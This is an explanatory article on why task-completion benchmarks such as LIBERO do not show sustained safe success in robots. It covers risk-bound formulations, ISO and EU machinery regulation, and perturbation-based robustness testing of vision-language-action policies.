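# Sustained safe success in robots, and why task-completion benchmarks do not show it

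## What robot benchmarks score and what sustained safe success requires

Sustained safe success is a standard for judging robots that choose their own movements. A robot meets it by doing its intended job reliably, despite changes in its surroundings and hardware, while the risk of harm stays within an acceptable limit. Yang, Chen and colleagues introduced the term in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a July 2026 survey on when robots that run learned software should be trusted.

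Most published results on such robots give only the share of attempts in which the robot reached its goal. Because of how researchers produce that number, it can be close to 100% for a robot that nobody should leave unsupervised in a warehouse.

### How a benchmark produces a success rate

A robot of this kind works in a loop, described in the survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026). Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns the action into motor commands, and the sensors measure the result. The policy is the program that turns measurements into actions, and is now usually a trained neural network. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements at a time. The policy in *MiniWAM* (2026), which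 is closely related to a VLA but also learns to predict how a scene will develop, outputs sixteen steps of motion. The robot carries out the first ten, and then the policy takes in new observations.

LIBERO is a widely used benchmark for these policies. It consists of simulated tasks for a robot arm, most of them on a tabletop or in a kitchen. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it for a different purpose, which was to study whether a robot that learns one task after another keeps what it learned before. They made 130 tasks and supplied 50 human demonstrations of each. Researchers who test VLAs today mostly use 40 of them, in four suites of ten:

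- In the Spatial suite the arm always puts a bowl on a plate, but two identical bowls stand in the scene and only their location tells them apart.
- In the Object suite each task has a different object to pick up and place.
- In the Goal suite the objects and their layout stay the same and the goal changes.
- The Long suite holds longer tasks that mix these demands.

One task is "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The file that describes the scene puts the bowl somewhere inside a five-centimetre square on the table and the cabinet inside a two-centimetre square, each at a fixed angle. There is also a plate on the table. The file then gives the success condition, which is that the top drawer is open and the bowl is in it. The simulation stops once both are true.

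An episode, also called a rollout, is one attempt, from a reset scene to success, failure or timeout. The usual protocol has 50 episodes per task, so 500 per suite and 2,000 in all. In *MiniWAM*'s account of it, trial number *i* loads the *i*-th saved starting state, and the arm then has at most 700 steps on the Long suite and 400 on the others. Whatever the arm did to the previous scene is gone. The success rate is the average over episodes, which Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, write as

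$$SR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}[\text{success}_i]$$

where *N* is the number of episodes and the term in the sum is 1 if episode *i* met the success condition and 0 if it did not. Nothing else about the episode enters the sum.

### What the score is good for

Tests on real robots are stronger evidence than simulated ones, but they are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly. Holiday Robotics (2026) notes in *HolidayFactory 1.0* that every trial takes hardware time and an operator's attention, someone has to prepare and reset the scene, and a failure can break the robot or whatever is near it. A simulator avoids nearly all of these problems. Two teams on different continents can run their policies from the same 2,000 starting states, so a difference in score reflects the policies more than chance differences in the layout.

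LIBERO has worked well as a measure of progress between methods. *Beyond Which* (2026) lists average scores of 75.1% for Octo and 76.5% for OpenVLA, two 2024 policies, and 98.9% for its own model. Scores rose most on the Long suite, from 51.1% for Octo to 97.6% for the new model. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 1,967 successes in 2,000 episodes, or 98.35%. A third of the 33 failures were in two tasks that involve drawers.

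These figures come from the policies' developers, but Wang and colleagues ran six released policies independently, with 6,000 episodes for each, and got averages between 96.52% and 98.10%. They regard only three of the six runs as fully faithful to the official procedure, but nothing in their results suggests that the high scores are an artefact of self-reporting. The results also show that the benchmark has nearly stopped separating the best policies. The six averages span only 1.58 percentage points, and several of the gaps between adjacent averages are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of one policy.

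A score of 97% is good evidence that a policy can do the benchmark's 40 tasks from the tested starting states, but it is not good evidence of how the policy would perform in a workplace.

### What the score leaves out

Task-completion scores leave out four things that matter when a robot is doing its job: harm it causes on the way to the goal, variation in its surroundings, faults in the robot itself, and operation over time.

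Harm done on the way to success is easiest to see in the drawer task. The success condition covers the drawer and the bowl but not the plate, and it sets no limit on force. An arm that sweeps the plate onto the floor and slams the bowl into the drawer scores the same as one that does the job gently. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such episodes are by replaying LIBERO with extra checks, including a ceiling on contact force and a limit on how far the arm may push objects unrelated to the task. Fifteen policies had success rates above 90%, and each still broke at least one check in 18% to 28% of its episodes. Those percentages depend on the limits chosen. Moving a neighbouring object by more than five millimetres counts as a violation, for example, though in many kitchens it would not matter. The paper presents its limits as stand-ins for use in a simulator,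 not as certification thresholds. Even allowing for that, the success rate does not reflect these violations. The simulated scenes also contain no people, so physical injury, the harm that matters most in a workplace, cannot occur in them.

The surroundings barely vary, by design, because the objects start within a few centimetres of the same place every time. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) calls this style of evaluation misleading and asks for tests that a policy cannot pass by memorization. Wang and colleagues measured the problem with LIBERO-Plus, a set of 10,030 altered versions of the tasks, and averaged the results over changes to the camera view, the robot, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of the objects. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which had the highest score on the standard tasks (98.10%), fell to 73.91%. π0.5, which had the lowest standard score of the six policies (96.52%),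 fell only to 85.31%. The Xiaomi result was still awaiting full verification, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a buyer who chose between these two by standard score would have chosen the one that did worse on the altered tasks.

Some kinds of change lower success much more than others. New lighting barely affected π0.5's success rate (96.76%), while a different camera view lowered it to 70.63%. In a real installation, a camera view usually changes because somebody bumped the camera or a bracket came loose, which is a fault in the robot. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests this kind of hardware drift directly. With the camera out of position at the fourth severity level, π0.5 dropped from 98.4% to 75.2% on the Spatial suite, and two weaker policies dropped from 74.2% and 66.4% to zero on the Long suite. A simulator cannot show how often a camera moves that far on a factory floor. But the standard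 protocol includes no such displacement, so a standard score does not reflect the drop.

LIBERO resets the scene after each episode, so it does not test operation over time. Holiday Robotics puts an episode at 30 seconds, which means a full evaluation of 2,000 independent episodes covers at most 17 hours of simulated motion, or about two working shifts. In a factory, parts keep arriving, racks fill and empty, and each job starts from the state the last one left. A bowl left upside down in the wrong corner affects only one episode in LIBERO, but a similar mistake on a production line can also block the next job until someone moves the object. Even when each failure is harmless, small failure rates add up over a long run. Holiday Robotics has built a set of simulated factory tasks without resets but has not yet compared policies on them.

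### What the definition adds

The definition by Yang and colleagues covers all four omissions. It requires a robot to complete its intended tasks reliably "under environmental and system variation while maintaining risk within acceptable bounds", and to keep doing so. The "system" is the robot itself, including its sensors, motors, computers and network links. Risk includes semantic, procedural and operational risks as well as physical harm, so a robot that handles a chemical gently but delivers the wrong one does not meet the standard. In their survey, Gao and colleagues set much the same aim of sustained and reliable completion under changing conditions. They treat robustness, efficiency, safety and autonomy as separate things to measure, where autonomy means how little the robot depends on human help.

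Yang and colleagues divide the requirement into two properties, task capability and safety. Task capability covers success, quality, speed and the ability to cope with new cases. Safety means that the robot obeys fixed constraints on what it may do and prefers the less risky of the actions that remain. A robot needs both properties, which the survey calls "not substitutable". A high average success rate can hide a rare but severe failure, such as an arm crushing someone's hand, and success on other trials does not make up for the injury. A robot that refused every job would pass most safety tests but be useless. The survey therefore sorts trials by both completion and safety, which gives four outcomes instead of two, because a robot can succeed or fail and can do either safely or unsafely.

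Engineers routinely trade capability against safety, for example by slowing an arm down so that it hits less hard and accepting fewer jobs per hour. The definition allows this as long as the robot stays above the minimum on both, but it does not let a surplus on one make up for a shortfall on the other. A single weighted score would, since enough extra completed jobs could always outweigh one more injury. Refusing to act is also not a reliable way to be safe, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, an immediate stop can be dangerous if the robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person.

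Yang and colleagues also want any claim to meet the standard to state its operating boundary, meaning the robot configuration, tasks, objects, places and supervision to which the claim applies. They want the boundary to specify tools, payloads, classes of object, workspace, the kinds of contact the robot may make, how near people may come, the state of the network and who is supervising. They reject labels such as "indoor operation" as too vague because these omit details that change the risk. A heavier gripper, for instance, changes how far the arm travels before it stops and how hard it presses, and tests with the old gripper do not measure those changes. The drop that *LIBERO-RIG* found after a change in camera position, with the same policy and tasks, is a fair illustration of why the boundary needs this much detail. The idea has a precedent in self-driving cars, whose makers specify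 an operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions for which they designed the system.

The survey offers a definition, a framework, a synthesis of other people's research and a proposed scale of trustworthiness levels, but no new experiments. It also sets no thresholds, on the grounds that acceptable performance and acceptable risk differ between applications. It therefore cannot show that any robot meets the standard, or that robots assessed in this way cause fewer accidents than others. It is useful as a list of what someone would have to demonstrate, but they would first have to define "acceptable" for the particular machine.

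### The tote robot

A hypothetical tote robot is an arm that moves totes, the plastic crates that warehouses use, from a pallet to a conveyor. It does 60 jobs an hour in eight-hour shifts, and people work near it. The job is plausible, since Holiday Robotics uses moving a single tote from pallet to conveyor to explain what it means by a job.

Suppose the seller advertises "97% success". A shift has 480 jobs, so if the warehouse resembles the test and each job is independent of the last, the buyer should expect about 14 failures per shift, or one every 33 minutes. The buyer cannot tell from this figure whether a failed job means a tote left on the pallet or one dropped beside somebody's foot, or how many of the 466 or so successes involved the arm striking the conveyor frame or passing too close to a worker. Nor can the buyer tell what happens with a dented tote, after a forklift nudges the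 camera mount, or after a bad placement leaves the stack leaning for the next job. And if a person has to walk over and clear every failure, the robot does not work unattended, whatever its success rate.

To give the buyer a usable claim, the seller would first specify the operating boundary: the specific arm, gripper and policy version, the size and weight of the totes, the loading bay, the minimum distance to people, and the name of the person on call. The seller would then state how often the robot finishes the job within that boundary without breaking a safety requirement, how often it needs help, and what limit on harm the tests support. If the warehouse later switched to heavier totes, the seller would have to show that the claim still held, even if the software had not changed.

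## Setting a bound on risk for a physical system

A risk bound is a stated limit on harm, such as a maximum contact force or a maximum number of harmful events per operating hour. Without a stated limit, the buyer can't check a promise that the tote robot will keep risk "within acceptable bounds". Setting the bound means choosing both a quantity to limit and a number, and the choice of quantity can change which of two robots is judged safer.

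### Five forms of bound

The simplest bound is a physical ceiling on something that an instrument can measure. At every moment *t* the robot must satisfy limits such as

$$F(t)\le F_{\max},\qquad p(t)\le p_{\max},\qquad v(t)\le v_{\max},\qquad d(t)\ge d_{\min}$$

where *F* is the contact force, *p* the contact pressure, *v* the arm's speed and *d* its distance from the nearest person, which has a floor instead of a ceiling. Force and pressure need separate limits because pressure is force divided by contact area. A push of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram tote, comes to 5 newtons per square centimetre through a padded surface of 20 square centimetres, and to 100 through a sharp corner of one square centimetre.

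The floor on distance depends on how quickly the arm can stop. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at speed $v_h$ while the arm moves towards the person at speed $v_r$. The sensors and computer take $T_r$ seconds to react, and the brakes then take $T_s$ seconds and $b$ metres to stop the arm. The system has to start reacting while the two are still at least

$$d_{\min}=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+b$$

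apart. Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and brakes that need 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres. The distance is then 0.89 metres. If a heavier gripper stretches the braking to 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres, the distance grows to 1.31 metres, and an installation that kept the old setting could let the arm hit the person before it stopped. (The values are invented, and a real calculation would add a margin for sensor error.)

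A rate bound limits how often dangerous failures happen:

$$\lambda=\frac{\mathbb{E}[N(T)]}{T}\le\lambda_{\max}$$

where *N*(*T*) is the number of dangerous failures in *T* hours of operation. If the rate stays constant and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *T* hours is $1-e^{-\lambda T}$. At one failure per 10,000 hours, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year has an 18% chance of at least one failure in that year.

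A budget on expected safety cost limits the average harm per episode. Each control step *t* gets a cost $c_t$, which is zero when nothing goes wrong, and the designer requires

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le B,\qquad C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t$$

where *T* is now the number of steps and *B* is the budget. The cost might be the number of newtons above a force limit, or simply 1 for every step in violation. This form suits training, because an average is comparatively easy to estimate and to push down.

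A limit on the probability of any violation, often called a chance constraint, ignores how bad a violation is and asks only whether one occurred:

$$P(C>0)\le\delta$$

The last form is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which limits the average harm in the worst share α of episodes. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}\le\kappa$$

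where κ is the limit. The minimum falls at the value of η that separates the worst share α from the rest, so the expression is that cut-off plus the average amount by which the bad episodes exceed it.

### Two robots with the same average harm

Suppose Robot A causes 1 unit of harm in 1% of its jobs, and Robot B causes 100 units in 0.01% of its jobs. Both do 60 jobs an hour.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
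|---|---|---|
| Average harm per job | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of any harm in a job | 1% | 0.01% |
| Harmful events per hour | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Average harm over the worst 1% of jobs | 1 | 1 |
| Average harm over the worst 0.1% of jobs | 1 | 10 |
| Harm in the worst single job | 1 | 100 |

A cost budget does not distinguish between these robots. Robot B scores 100 times better under a limit on the chance of any violation, and under a rate bound that counts all harmful events alike. But if 1 unit is a bruise and 100 units is a crushed hand, many people would rather work beside Robot A. Only CVaR over the worst 0.1% of jobs and a ceiling on the harm from any single event rank Robot A as safer. Robot A's CVaR is 1 unit, because every job in its worst 0.1% causes 1 unit of harm. Robot B's is 10 units, because one in ten of its worst 0.1% causes 100 units and the rest cause none.

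A weakness of CVaR is that the result depends on the choice of α. Over the worst 1% of jobs the two robots tie again, because 99 harmless jobs are averaged with each one in which Robot B hurts somebody. An assessor who chose α after seeing the data could therefore show either a tie or a difference. A small α also leaves few jobs to measure. In 10,000 test jobs the worst 0.1% is ten jobs, and there is a 37% chance that Robot B's severe event would not occur during the test.

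The unit of time also matters. A violation chance of 0.0001 per control step can reach 6% over a 600-step episode (600 times 0.0001). If the steps are independent, the figure is $1-(1-0.0001)^{600}$, or 5.8%. It is much lower if violations come in runs. For instance, if every unsafe contact lasts 20 steps, the same per-step chance means that only 0.3% of episodes contain one. A designer who doesn't know how violations cluster would need a per-step chance below about 0.00000017 to keep the chance for the whole episode to 0.0001. Readers therefore can't infer much about the risk over a job or a shift from a published per-step probability unless the developer also gives the number of steps and some idea of the clustering.

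In practice, a usable bound combines a limit on force or pressure, which defines what counts as a harmful contact, with a limit on the rate or probability of such contacts.

### What the standards cover

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1, whose third edition came out in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers the robot itself and treats it as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the stage that completes the machine, when someone gives the robot a gripper, a job and a place to work.

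For work near people, ISO includes clauses on two methods that match the physical ceilings above. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person comes closer. Power and force limiting allows contact but requires the robot to keep it below harmful levels. Other clauses in Part 1 cover limits on stopping time and distance, setting the payload, and changes to component parts. These are related because a heavier payload usually lengthens the stop.

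The force and pressure limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It sets limits by body region, because a push that a thigh would absorb could injure a face, so no single force limit works for a whole robot. Somebody has to work out which parts of the body the arm could reach in that loading bay, including the head of a worker who bends down to pick up a dropped label.

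Two further standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, concern the control system and express the bound on risk as a rate. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. Both apply to safety functions, such as stopping the arm when a person crosses a line on the floor. IEC 61508 grades these functions into four safety integrity levels, and ISO 13849 into five performance levels. For functions that work continuously or often, each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, with fewer allowed at higher grades.

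A performance level limits how often a safety function fails dangerously, but buyers can easily misread it as a limit on how often the robot hurts someone. A stopping function can fail dangerously on an empty night shift without injuring anyone. A learned policy can also swing a tote at a worker while every sensor, relay and brake works correctly. Whether the worker gets hurt then depends on whether the safety function covers that movement and acts in time. A high performance level for the emergency stop is therefore good evidence that the stop is reliable, but almost no evidence about how the policy will behave.

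Much less is settled for robots that move around. Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers industrial environments and excludes consumer products, medical and healthcare robots, and service robots in places open to the public. It could therefore cover a humanoid robot that carries totes in a closed warehouse, but not the same robot in a shop or a home. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed policy in the US, the EU and the UK and found no developed process for certifying robots that roam through homes, shops and schools. It also found that it was unclear which regulator would be responsible.

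Legged robots also cannot rely on a protective stop as a bolted-down arm usually can, because a two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore calls for a "minimum-risk transition" that depends on the task, such as putting the load down before kneeling. A risk bound for such a robot has to include harm from this transition as well as from normal work, so limiting speed or force in normal operation is not enough.

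### What EU law requires, and from when

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 as the European Union's main law on robot safety. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, confirms that it applies from 20 January 2027. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, manufacturers apply only the Directive up to 19 January and only the Regulation from the next day. Some older pages give 14 January. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a notice from the agricultural machinery industry, explains that the original text had that date and that a corrigendum later changed it.

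A manufacturer must show that a machine meets the essential health and safety requirements in the Regulation's Annex III, then draw up a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and supply instructions. Most machinery does not need an outside assessor. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six higher-risk categories for which third-party assessment is compulsory. Two of them concern machine learning, and IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, a page from a company that sells compliance software, quotes both. One is safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving". The other is machinery with such systems built in, though the outside assessment covers only those systems.

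For the tote robot, this probably means that a learned camera system that detects people and slows the arm needs an outside assessor. The policy that picks up totes probably does not need one, because its purpose is to move totes rather than protect people. This reading is tentative because industry groups have complained that the meaning of these categories is unclear. For example, a network that its maker trains once and then freezes is a borderline case of "self-evolving".

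Some requirements cover more than the protective parts. Perlo and colleagues quote a provision that a machine with autonomous behaviour must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", which is close to the idea of an operating boundary. They also quote a requirement that it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe, and ask what that means for a highly autonomous robot. It could mean stopping an action in progress or sending a software update the next day. According to them, the Regulation also requires data about safety-related decisions to be kept for a year, while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months. A manufacturer who kept the data for a year would satisfy both, though Perlo and colleagues call the requirements contradictory.

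The EU has since reduced the overlap between the two laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under it, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis from a French body on occupational risks, says this reorganises duties rather than removing them, but that the practical effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

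The omnibus also rewrote the definition of a safety component. Under the new wording, a component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers health and safety. Software used solely for automation or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, does not count. The tote policy is a harder case than it first appears, because without an independent safeguard it could plausibly meet the second test. This is one practical reason, besides the protection itself, to give the arm a separate protective system.

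Numerical limits come mostly from harmonised standards. A manufacturer who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), the Commission reported in April that it had nearly finished reviewing around 670 existing standards, and that it would attach restrictions to any that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. EUROGIP noted in August that no harmonised standard on AI was yet available under the Machinery Regulation. Until one is, manufacturers may use standards harmonised under the AI Act for the same purpose. The essential requirements apply with or without a standard, so in January 2027 a robot maker may have a clear legal duty but no agreed figure for meeting it.

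### Proof for every scenario, or residual risk below a threshold

A provision that a robot must never leave its movement space contains no probability. Taken literally, it asks for a guarantee that covers every situation. He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write that aim as

$$\forall s\in Env:\quad (S,s)\models \text{safe}$$

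where *S* is the robot system, *s* is a scenario (a sequence of events in the environment *Env*), and "safe" means the absence of failures such as collisions, falls and excessive contact forces. They call this provable deterministic safety and argue that robots with large learned models should aim for something else, which they call provable probabilistic safety:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[f(s)]<\theta$$

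Here *P* is the distribution of scenarios the robot will meet, *f*(*s*) is a harm score that is zero in a safe scenario, and θ is a threshold fixed in advance. A developer would prove that the remaining risk is below θ, improve the robot, and then prove that the risk is below a smaller value.

They object to the deterministic aim mainly on grounds of feasibility. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. The time needed to verify a neural network can also grow exponentially with its size, and current verification methods handle only some kinds of network. Engineers can simplify the problem by treating everything outside a well-understood region as unsafe, but the robot may then spend so much time avoiding harmless situations that it becomes useless. They know of nobody who has established that a self-driving car will never crash on real roads. They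 do not want to rely on ordinary testing either, because a test record without a proven bound guarantees nothing, and the failures that matter are too rare to appear often in ordinary data.

A good argument for deterministic guarantees is that a proof covering every scenario requires no estimate of *P*, so it still holds when the warehouse hires new staff or moves the pallets. It also requires no data on rare accidents, which is scarce. Such a proof is realistic for some parts of a robot. Engineers have long applied formal methods to simple systems, and a speed limiter that reads the motor encoders and operates independently of the neural network is fairly simple.

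Even a deterministic guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. A proof that a robot arm always stops within 15 centimetres assumes a maximum load, working brakes and a correctly mounted sensor. If somebody fits a heavier gripper or knocks the sensor, the proof no longer applies, and it provides no way to detect this. The deterministic approach therefore shifts the uncertainty to whether the assumptions hold when the robot is in use.

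He and colleagues end up combining the two. They propose choosing a region Ω of scenarios in which formal proof is possible and using statistics outside it:

$$f(s)=0\ \text{ for all } s\in\Omega,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P,\;s\notin\Omega}[f(s)]<\theta$$

For the tote robot, Ω might contain every scenario in which the person detector and the brakes work within specification and nobody is already within the stopping distance when a movement starts. The remaining scenarios, such as a worker stepping out from behind the pallet, would need a statistical bound. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the two formulas suggest, because most of it is about how large Ω can be for a particular machine.

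The statistical part is harder than taking the average of a test. He and colleagues show that the measured average has to leave room for three errors:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f(s_i)+\Delta_f+\Delta_E+\Delta_P<\theta$$

The first term is the average harm score across the *n* tested scenarios. $\Delta_f$ is the error from the robot behaving differently in the test than in real use, for example because a simulator models friction badly. $\Delta_E$ is the sampling error from running only *n* scenarios, and it shrinks as *n* grows. $\Delta_P$ is the error from testing on the wrong mix of scenarios.

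More testing reduces only $\Delta_E$, and for a robot near people $\Delta_P$ may well be the largest of the three. Suppose a test team never thinks of workers who reach across the conveyor to grab a label. If a worker does this in one job in 100,000 and the arm hits them one time in five, that adds two harmful contacts per million jobs, and further trials on the original scenarios would never reveal it. He and colleagues suggest using generative models to learn the distribution from observed data. That should help with recorded situations, but it is less clear how a developer would bound the error from unrecorded ones. Their article is a proposal with a research roadmap and does not prove a bound for a working robot.

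The form of the bound causes a problem here too. For simplicity, the paper gives every unsafe scenario a score of 1, so the average is a plain failure rate. By that measure Robot B, which on rare occasions crushes a hand, is a hundred times safer than Robot A. The paper notes that the same approach works with graded scores, but a graded average would rate the two robots as equal. To reflect a preference for Robot A, θ would have to limit a tail measure such as CVaR or apply to severe harm separately. He and colleagues list CVaR among the statistical techniques that could support a proof.

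### Who decides what is acceptable

None of this mathematics supplies a value for θ. He and colleagues give two examples of thresholds from other fields. For aircraft, they cite a figure of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour from a European certification specification. For self-driving cars, they cite a crash rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ "per population", from a survey of public opinion in which about half of the respondents found that risk acceptable. They treat this rate as the point at which cars are ready for large-scale use, which is justified only if a bare majority may accept a risk on behalf of everyone on the road.

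*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets no thresholds, so whoever writes the claim chooses the bound on risk. This will usually be the seller, who knows the machine best and also gains the most from a loose bound.

Several European industry associations, including the materials handling association, asked the Commission to delay the Machinery Regulation's outside assessment of AI safety functions until at least 24 months after official guidance on the subject was complete. They argued that companies could not design for requirements whose meaning was not yet settled. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, strongly opposed the request in November 2025. According to IBF Solutions' summary, ETUC argued that machines that rely on AI for a safety function are high-risk for good reason, and that a delay would lead to more non-compliant machines. By March 2026 the associations had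 dropped the AI part of their request without giving a reason, but kept the part on cybersecurity.

Companies do need to know what a category means before they design for it, but while they wait, workers beside the machine bear a risk they did not choose. Perlo and colleagues would give the decision to public authorities, through mandatory safety evaluation and certification before deployment. They doubt that existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locking mechanisms, could do this work.

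Whoever sets the bound, it matters whether they do so before or after testing. He et al. want a threshold that is both feasible and acceptable, but a threshold can meet one requirement without meeting the other. If developers first find out what they can prove and then declare that level acceptable, the bound only reflects the state of their testing and does not protect anyone. A buyer can easily guard against this by writing the bound into the contract before the trials begin and asking the workers' safety representatives to agree to it.

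### A bound for the tote robot

Suppose the buyer, the seller and the warehouse staff agree to allow the tote robot at most one harmful contact per 10,000 operating hours. A harmful contact is any contact between a person and the arm, the gripper or a tote that exceeds the agreed force or pressure limit for the body part touched. This rate is an illustration and does not come from any standard.

At 60 jobs an hour, 10,000 hours is 600,000 jobs, so the bound allows about 1.7 harmful contacts per million jobs. Those hours amount to 1,250 eight-hour shifts, or five years of work for a robot that runs one shift a day, 250 days a year. If the policy takes ten control steps a second, each one-minute job has 600 steps, and the bound allows about three harmful contacts per billion steps.

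The advertised 97% success rate is far too imprecise to show whether the robot meets the bound. It implies 30,000 failed jobs per million. If one failed job in 18,000 hurts somebody, injuries from failed jobs alone reach the bound, before counting any from contact during successful jobs. The amount of testing needed to support such a low injury rate is a separate problem.

The bound is 100,000 times looser than the aircraft figure, though that figure covers events far worse than a hard knock on the arm. It allows each robot one harmful contact in five years, so a company with 50 robots could expect ten a year. The bound also does not separate minor contacts from severe ones, the same weakness that made Robot B look good. A sensible contract would add a much lower limit for permanent injuries and a speed limit near people that applies at all times.

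Engineers can also divide the bound between the policy and its safeguards. Suppose that once every 100 hours the policy makes a movement that would hurt someone, and an independent protective stop catches 99 out of 100 of these movements. Harmful contact then happens once every 10,000 hours, exactly at the limit. This calculation holds only if the policy and the stop fail for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same camera and a forklift knocks it out of position, the policy may misjudge where a worker is while the stop fails to detect them. Until the camera is back in position, harmful contacts could happen as often as once every 100 hours, or more often if the displaced view also causes the policy to make more mistakes.

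## Varying the environment

Repeated trials in an unchanged scene cannot show how the tote robot would cope with a crooked pallet or new lights. A tester has to change the scene and decide what to change, by how much, and whether to make several changes at once. The score depends heavily on these decisions. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that succeeded in 95% of trials under altered lighting but in only 61% of trials in which the arm started from an unfamiliar pose.

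### What to change, and how far

It helps to ask whether a policy that replayed a memorised movement would pass. If the tester recolours a bowl or rewords the instruction, the bowl stays where it was and the old movement still works. If the tester moves the bowl, the old movement misses. The common changes therefore support different conclusions:

| Change | A high score suggests that the policy | A high score does not show that the policy |
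|---|---|---|
| Position of the target object | locates the object and adjusts its path | recognises new objects |
| Colour, texture or size of objects | tolerates a new appearance | looks at the object at all |
| Camera view | can relate a new view to the arm's movements | would notice that someone had knocked the camera |
| Lighting or background | tolerates different-looking images | copes with objects in new places |
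| Wording of the instruction | tolerates paraphrases | uses the instruction at all |
| Extra objects in the scene | still goes to the right object | avoids hitting the others |

The size of a change matters as much as its kind. *LIBERO-PRO* sets a limit $\delta_k$ on each kind of change *k* and requires

$$\mathrm{dist}_k\big(x,x^{(k)}\big)\le\delta_k$$

where *x* is part of the original task, such as an object's position, and $x^{(k)}$ is the altered version. If the distance is in centimetres, a tester can raise the limit step by step and see where the policy starts to fail.

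*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts altered tasks into five difficulty levels according to how often four existing policies succeed on them. This works well for comparing policies, but a level does not correspond to a fixed number of centimetres or degrees, so a buyer who knows that the camera in the loading bay sits ten degrees off its usual angle cannot tell which level that is.

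### Moving objects and changing the task

LIBERO-PRO, from October 2025, alters the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. Policies that scored above 90% on the standard tasks succeeded far less often when objects were moved or the task changed. When objects were moved, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, while π0.5 kept a 38% success rate on the Goal suite. Changes to appearance and wording reduced success much less.

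*LIBERO-PRO* attributes this pattern to memorisation and supports this with simple demonstrations. In one task, the arm has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the testers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they left the space empty, the arm closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm still fetched the salad dressing.

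Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, found a problem in the released code for the task test. The code changes the goal, for instance to a different object, but the usual software for running these tests takes the instruction from the file name, which stays the same. A policy would then receive the old instruction and fail for following it. In an independent re-run with the correct instruction, π0.5's success on changed tasks rose from 4% to 26%. That result comes from an online issue thread, and Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instruction each published result used. Still, the near-zero scores on changed tasks are weaker evidence of memorisation than they first appear.

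The same problem could make the wording test meaningless, because a policy that always receives the original wording is repeating the standard test. The position results are more reliable. In the same re-run, π0.5 succeeded 27% of the time when objects had changed places, compared with 21% on the benchmark's leaderboard.

### Seven kinds of change

LIBERO-Plus varies the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction, as well as the layout, camera view, lighting, background and image noise mentioned earlier. In their first experiments, Fei and colleagues tested ten policies under these changes. The success rate of π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a different camera view and to 6.6% with a different starting pose. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2% respectively, but was 92.4% with new backgrounds and 85.8% with new lighting.

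Fei and colleagues describe the changes behind drops from 95% to below 30% as modest. Some are, such as turning the camera by two to ten degrees, but others move the camera to twice its original distance or well round to one side of the scene. A sensible installer would retrain the policy after moving the camera that far. The large drops show that these policies depend on the camera position they trained with, but not that a small bump would have the same effect.

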